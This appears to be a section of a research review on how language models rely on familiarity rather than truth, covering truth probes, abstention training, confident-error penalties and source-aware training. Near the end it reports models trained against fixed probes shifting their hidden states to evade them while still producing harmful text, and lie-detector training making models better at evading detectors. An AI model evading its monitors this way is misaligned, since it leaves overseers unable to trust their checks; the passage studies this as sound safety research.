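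The success of probes on fiction makes the objection harder to dismiss. Ying and colleagues' probes were trained on facts about the world, but they also separated correct statements about novels from incorrect ones. For example, texts about *The Lord of the Rings* consistently describe Frodo carrying a ring to Mordor, although this never happened in the real world. The probes may have been detecting what is usually written about a subject or what is true within the story, since the two are hard to tell apart in this case.

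One reply is to use statements too specific for anyone to hold an opinion about. Few people have considered whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) equals 13, so a probe that classifies such equations correctly can't rely on popular opinion. Poulis and colleagues could read the truth of arithmetic statements from hidden states, though only in later layers, and they found truth directions reliable mainly for factual recall. Arithmetic also leaves a confound, because a model that can work out the answer will also assign the correct number a higher probability.

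Another reply is that a lie detector only needs to identify what the model believes, even if that belief came from popular opinion. Von Klinski and colleagues take this approach and define a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently as an ordinary assistant. Their probe's outputs still matched those answers when the model was playing a flat-earther, so the probe was not just tracking the character's opinions. But they discarded every question that the assistant answered incorrectly, so their data can't separate default belief from truth, and probably can't separate it from common belief either.

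Someone worried about popular falsehoods wants to know when the model is mistaken, but even a probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would repeat its mistakes. Probes classified most of Slocum and colleagues' implanted falsehoods as true. These classifications reflected what the model had learned from text, whether or not it was correct.

Existing probes also don't reliably detect a model's beliefs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models whose hidden beliefs contradicted their statements, and used the models' written reasoning to confirm those beliefs. Every detector based on hidden states or log-probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A detector that used the written reasoning did better, partly because Cooney had selected the models using the same kind of evidence.

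The most direct test would use popular misconceptions that a model correctly rejects when asked plainly. Suppose a model answers, in several wordings, that vitamin C does not prevent colds, but a probe gives the sentence "Vitamin C prevents colds" a high truth score. The score would then reflect common belief, or the claim's familiarity, rather than the facts or the model's own answer. A low score would count against both explanations, provided the probe had not been trained on misconceptions labelled false. Obscure truths would still be needed, because a probe could pass this test by giving low scores to well-known claims in general.

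## Can training teach a model not to rely on familiarity?

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know", penalise it for confident errors, or label its training text with sources. Each method can reduce the number of false statements the model makes. But a model that makes fewer may just have become more cautious, or may rely on familiarity even more than before.

### More caution or less reliance on familiarity

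Suppose that a model accepts a claim when an internal score exceeds a threshold *c*, and that the score combines truth, familiarity and random noise:

$$\text{score}=aT+bF+\varepsilon$$

Here *T* is 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, *F* is 1 for a familiar claim and −1 for an unfamiliar one, and *ε* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the model starts with *a* = *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0, a developer could raise *c* to 1 or reduce *b* to 0.2. The model would then accept these shares of claims:

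| Claim | Before | Higher threshold | Less weight on familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar truth | 95% | 73% | 84% |
| Familiar falsehood | 50% | 16% | 27% |
| Unfamiliar truth | 50% | 16% | 73% |
| Unfamiliar falsehood | 5% | under 1% | 16% |

With equal numbers of each kind, the higher threshold cuts the share of falsehoods accepted from 28% to 8%, while reducing the weight on familiarity cuts it only to 22%. A benchmark that counted only false statements would therefore favour the higher threshold, even though a model with that threshold can't tell a familiar falsehood from an unfamiliar truth. A model shows less reliance on familiarity when it accepts fewer familiar falsehoods and more unfamiliar truths.

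### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model learns when it is finetuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) on questions whose answers it doesn't know. They asked Llama 2 7B each trivia question 12 times and counted the wrong answers to measure unfamiliarity. When they finetuned the model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, it also gave that answer more often to new unfamiliar questions. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers regardless of familiarity, the model's use of the phrase no longer depended on how unfamiliar a question was.

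A model that can't learn the individual answers may reduce its training loss by learning one response that suits all unfamiliar questions reasonably well. A multiple-choice experiment supports this. When the answers to unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, the model's answers to new unfamiliar questions drifted towards an even split between B and C.

This measure of unfamiliarity actually measures ignorance. If a model answered a question with the same popular misconception all 12 times, the question would count as completely unfamiliar, and the model would learn to answer "I don't know". That is a good response to teach, but the training may not carry over to other misconceptions. Cheang and colleagues' refusal training worked much less well on new errors based on familiar associations than on other errors.

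Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, trained on a signal inside the model instead of on written answers. They asked each question ten times and called it known if at least seven answers were right, and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They then averaged the hidden states at the end of the question for each group and set a target for every question:

$$\text{target}(x)=h(x)\pm\alpha\,(\mu_{\text{unknown}}-\mu_{\text{known}})$$

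The sign is positive for unknown questions and negative for known ones, so the targets move the two groups further apart. Yang and colleagues trained part of a single layer to produce these targets. This training made the model decline more unknown questions without steering during use.

They tested the method on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. The last column below gives *d′*, the measure that separates memory from bias in source tests, calculated from their figures. Here, *d′* measures how well a model's decisions to answer distinguish known questions from unknown ones.

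| Test questions and training | Known questions answered | Unknown questions answered | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, before training | 92% | 51% | 1.39 |
| TriviaQA, ordinary finetuning | 85% | 35% | 1.41 |
| TriviaQA, CASAL | 88% | 32% | 1.65 |
| PopQA, before training | 82% | 74% | 0.25 |
| PopQA, ordinary finetuning | 79% | 24% | 1.52 |
| PopQA, CASAL | 81% | 23% | 1.60 |

On TriviaQA, ordinary finetuning mostly raised the threshold, while CASAL made the model slightly better at distinguishing the two groups. On PopQA, both methods made it much better at this. But models tend to know more about popular subjects, so a model could improve on PopQA by declining to answer whenever a name is unfamiliar. The training may have strengthened the link between familiar names and answering that Anthropic found in Claude's refusal circuit.

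Yang and colleagues also trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA, a different set of questions about people, films, songs and cities. The share of unknown questions answered fell from 50.7% to 11.7%. The size of this drop is uncertain because two of the starting figures for EntityQA are identical to those for TriviaQA, and the starting accuracy differs from the EntityQA figure elsewhere in the paper.

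*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) shows why familiarity would be a poor signal for training a model when to answer. In Bielik, a family of Polish language models, simple statistics of the hidden states separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.98. But the number of familiar athletes the models could reliably answer questions about ranged from 0 to 19 out of 42 across model sizes, and none of the statistics tracked that number. If developers trained the weakest model to answer whenever a name was familiar, it would decline questions about unfamiliar people but keep inventing facts about all 42 athletes.

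Some methods train models to abstain using fluency itself as the signal. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, computed the average log-probability of each answer's tokens. They trained models to say "I'm not sure" when that average was low and to repeat their own answer when it was high, without checking which answers were right. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of given answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, though the model answered only 38% of the questions. Training with correct and incorrect labels lowered that share to 14.9%, but the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

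So fluency can be a useful signal, but this method can't correct a fluent falsehood and instead trains the model to repeat it. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all items were wrong answers given too confidently for the signal to flag. That figure must come from a more permissive threshold than the main results, where wrong answers made up no more than about 7% of all items. But at any threshold, the method removes the least fluent answers first.

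Nguyen and colleagues found more promising signals in the parts of a model that favour answering or abstaining. They trained a small separate network to use these signals to decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own, with 2.5 times fewer needless abstentions. Raising the model's threshold for answering would have caused more needless abstentions, so the network must have been using information that the model had underused. But the unanswerable questions either lacked necessary information or had no definite answer, so the result doesn't show that the network can recognise a popular falsehood.

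### Penalising confident errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary tests teach models to guess. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing can only help. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. For a model that is right with probability *p*, the expected score is:

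$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 3 points at a level of 0.75 (the paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points at a level of 0.9.

Consider a model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.91 as the capital of Australia because many websites copied the error, and gives a correct but obscure answer a probability of 0.60. If it treats these probabilities as its confidence, it expects these scores:

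| Answer | No penalty | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar falsehood | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Unfamiliar truth | 0.60 | −0.60 | −3.00 |

Without a penalty, the model gives both the true answer and the false one. With either penalty, it gives only the false one, and its total score falls from 1 to −3 or −9. The lower score exposes the problem, but the rule can't help the model detect the mistake before answering.

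Using the score as a reward in training can do more, because repeatedly losing points for "Sydney" will make the model less likely to give that answer. This training will reduce other popular falsehoods only if the model learns something that those falsehoods have in common. Kalai and colleagues treat errors copied from training text as a separate cause of hallucination, and note that post-training already reduces some common misconceptions.

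Kang and colleagues tested how the penalty for abstaining affects a model's guessing. In both versions of their experiment, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When abstaining had no penalty, it abstained more instead, which is the better choice when its chance of being right is below 60%.

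For longer answers, Kang and colleagues trained a second model to score facts, using examples that mostly gave unfamiliar material low scores. With this scorer as the reward, 64% of the facts in generated biographies were true, compared with 53% with a standard scorer and 47% with ordinary finetuning. For film and book plots, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%. The model also gave at least about as many true facts as before, so it wasn't just writing less. But a scorer that gives unfamiliar claims low marks would also discourage obscure truths, and Kang and colleagues did not test true and false claims of equal familiarity.

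Developers also have to decide how much to pay for "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing this reward gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when such a reward makes a model give up answering altogether. If a correct answer pays *r*, an abstention pays *b* and the model's answers are right with probability *p*, their simplest prediction is that it keeps answering when:

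$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

In one experiment, a small model initially answered about 70% of school maths problems correctly. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.6, the ratio of the average reward for answering to the reward for abstaining is about 1.17. Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 0.8 lowers the ratio to 0.88 and may teach the model to abstain on almost everything. Across seven conditions, including tasks other than abstention, no training run with a ratio above 1 collapsed in this way. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 recovered because the model's answers improved during training. These results can guide the choice of a safe threshold, but they don't show how to change the information the model compares with it.

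Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and add a Brier score to the reward. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward has the form:

$$y-(q-y)^2$$

For any answer, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. This training reportedly improved both accuracy and calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy.

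A calibrated model can still fail to tell familiar truths from familiar falsehoods. If 90% of the answers that seem equally familiar are right, and the model has no other evidence, it does best by stating 90% confidence in all of them. The average Brier penalty is then 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. Telling the right answers from the wrong ones could reduce the penalty to zero, so the reward favours separating them, but the model can be perfectly calibrated without doing so.

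### Training on sources as well as claims

A model could discount a popular falsehood if it learned in training which sources to trust. The simplest step is to teach it where it learned something. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100,000 documents about invented people, giving each document its own identifier. They then taught the model to cite the identifiers for half the documents and tested it on the other half.

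When a document's identifier followed every sentence, the model put the right document first for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. It also answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.9% without identifiers. Placing the identifier only once, at the end of each document, worked badly unless the model learned to write out the rest of the document before citing it. Shuffling the sentences in repeated copies of a document was also necessary, much as Allen-Zhu and Li had found for learning facts.

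Training can therefore leave a usable record of a claim's source, which ordinary pretraining mostly doesn't. But that record helps only if the model has also learned how reliable the source is, and every document in this experiment was accurate. Each fact appeared in only one document, apart from the shuffled copies, so the experiment couldn't test whether the model would distinguish ten independent reports from one report and nine copies of it.

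*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method for ordinary web text in which developers put each page's address before its text for most of training, then remove the addresses at the end so that the model can work without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster, and adding a suitable address to the prompt improved performance and reduced harmful output. An address could help the model learn that a particular error is common on forums and rare in reference works. This would be useful only if the model favoured the reference works when the prompt names no source, and the experiments did not test that for popular falsehoods. The developers do not know why the method works, and *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) questions whether it helps in general.

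The most relevant experiment tests whether models learn more from sources that have proved reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), a model with 2.8 billion parameters learned meaningless aliases for famous people. Each definition of an alias began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters. If a definition with the first tag said that an alias stood for Cleopatra, for example, the training questions about that alias had answers that fitted Cleopatra. If the definition had the second tag, the answers never fitted the person it named.

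The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but no questions. When they tested it on questions about the new aliases, it used the definitions with the reliable tag slightly more. The training loss was almost identical for the two kinds of definition, so they were about equally fluent for the model, but it didn't treat them as equally true. This would be expected if the model relied less on fluency.

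The model seems more likely to have done this by learning less from the unreliable definitions than by remembering their source. When the tag came at the start of the definition, as in the main experiment, a linear probe could not recover from the model's hidden states which tag an alias had come with. A person who remembers that a liar told them something can reconsider it if the liar turns out to have been honest, but a model that never properly learned the claim would have to see it again.

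The effect has so far appeared only in artificial data, and it depended on the order of words in the definitions. In one test, the model learned more from a tag it had never seen than from the reliable tag, so it may have learned to discount the unreliable tag rather than to rely on the reliable one. When a tag was right only 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers, so a usually reliable source's occasional errors could be especially convincing. Slocum and colleagues didn't first show their model that some sources were more reliable than others, which may be why a source's apparent standing made no difference in their experiments.

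### The risk of training against a probe

Developers could also include a probe's score in the training loss, for example by penalising the model whenever a familiarity probe gives a high score to a claim the model is judging. But the model could reduce the penalty by changing only what the probe measures. If the answer depends on a direction that has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the probe's, moving the model's activations 5 units against the probe's direction shifts them by only 0.5 units along the direction that affects the answer. The probe's score would fall, but the model would still rely on familiarity.

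*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this kind of failure in models trained against probes for harmful text. If the probe stayed fixed, the models' hidden states soon moved to the side it classed as harmless, but the models kept producing harmful text. Updating the probe after every training step made the models less harmful, and a similar method made the reasoning model Qwen3-14B more honest. New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty afterwards, so the training had not hidden them.

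But changing the behaviour a probe targets doesn't guarantee the behaviour developers wanted. The retrained model rarely refused harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, for example, it gave a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish. The honesty test compared what the model said under pressure with what it otherwise claimed to believe, so a model that believed a popular falsehood would pass. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes earlier work by Cundy and Gleave in which training with lie detectors made models either honest or better at evading the detectors, depending on the setup.

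Penalising familiarity could also do harm if it erased the signal, because a model needs a signal of whether a name is familiar, if only to decline questions about people it has no information on. Developers want the model's judgement of truth not to depend on familiarity, and a probe can't measure that dependence just by reading hidden states. Rewarding the model for high scores on a truth probe could be worse. If the probe partly detects familiarity, as the evidence suggests some do, the training would reward the model for saying familiar things.

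An accurate truth probe may not show what the model relies on. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, a probe fitted before training could still recover the right answer from the hidden states after reward training had led the model to give the wrong one.

### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on all four combinations of truth and familiarity and then reported results for familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar truths separately. Such an experiment would need a training set with equal numbers of each combination, and rewards that depend only on whether the model judges a claim correctly. A comparison model would train on the usual mix, in which most truths are familiar and most falsehoods are not. If training on the balanced set reduces reliance on familiarity, the model trained on it should accept fewer familiar falsehoods and more unfamiliar truths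 than the comparison model, as in the last column of the first table.

The unfamiliar truths should be facts the model can already recall, because teaching it new facts can lower its accuracy on other questions. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on facts it either knew or didn't know. After long training, its accuracy on a separate set of questions was 33.3% when trained only on known facts and 17.8% when trained only on unknown ones. Steering a single feature raised the 17.8% to 23.8%, mostly by restoring facts that the model trained on known facts could recall. Some of the lost knowledge was therefore still in the model but harder to retrieve. A crossed training set full of unknown truths could do similar damage and hide any benefit of the training.

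Invented names can't replace obscure ones. *HalluHard* (2026) suggests that niche subjects often leave some traces in training data while invented ones leave no consistent trace, so a model may detect an invented subject without being any better at judging claims about obscure real ones.

To control familiarity exactly, experimenters could use made-up facts and present each one either once or 100 times, in varied wording. Questions elsewhere in the training data would establish which version of each fact was true, as in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment. The test should also include popular misconceptions that the model rejects when asked plainly. Neither these misconceptions nor their subjects should appear in the crossed training, or the model could pass by memorising a list of myths.

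After training, the experimenters should fit a new familiarity probe and steer the model's hidden states along its direction. The probe should still distinguish familiar claims from unfamiliar ones, but steering should no longer change which claims the model accepts. They should also include many familiar true claims, because a model trained on misconceptions might learn that any well-known claim in a quiz is probably false.
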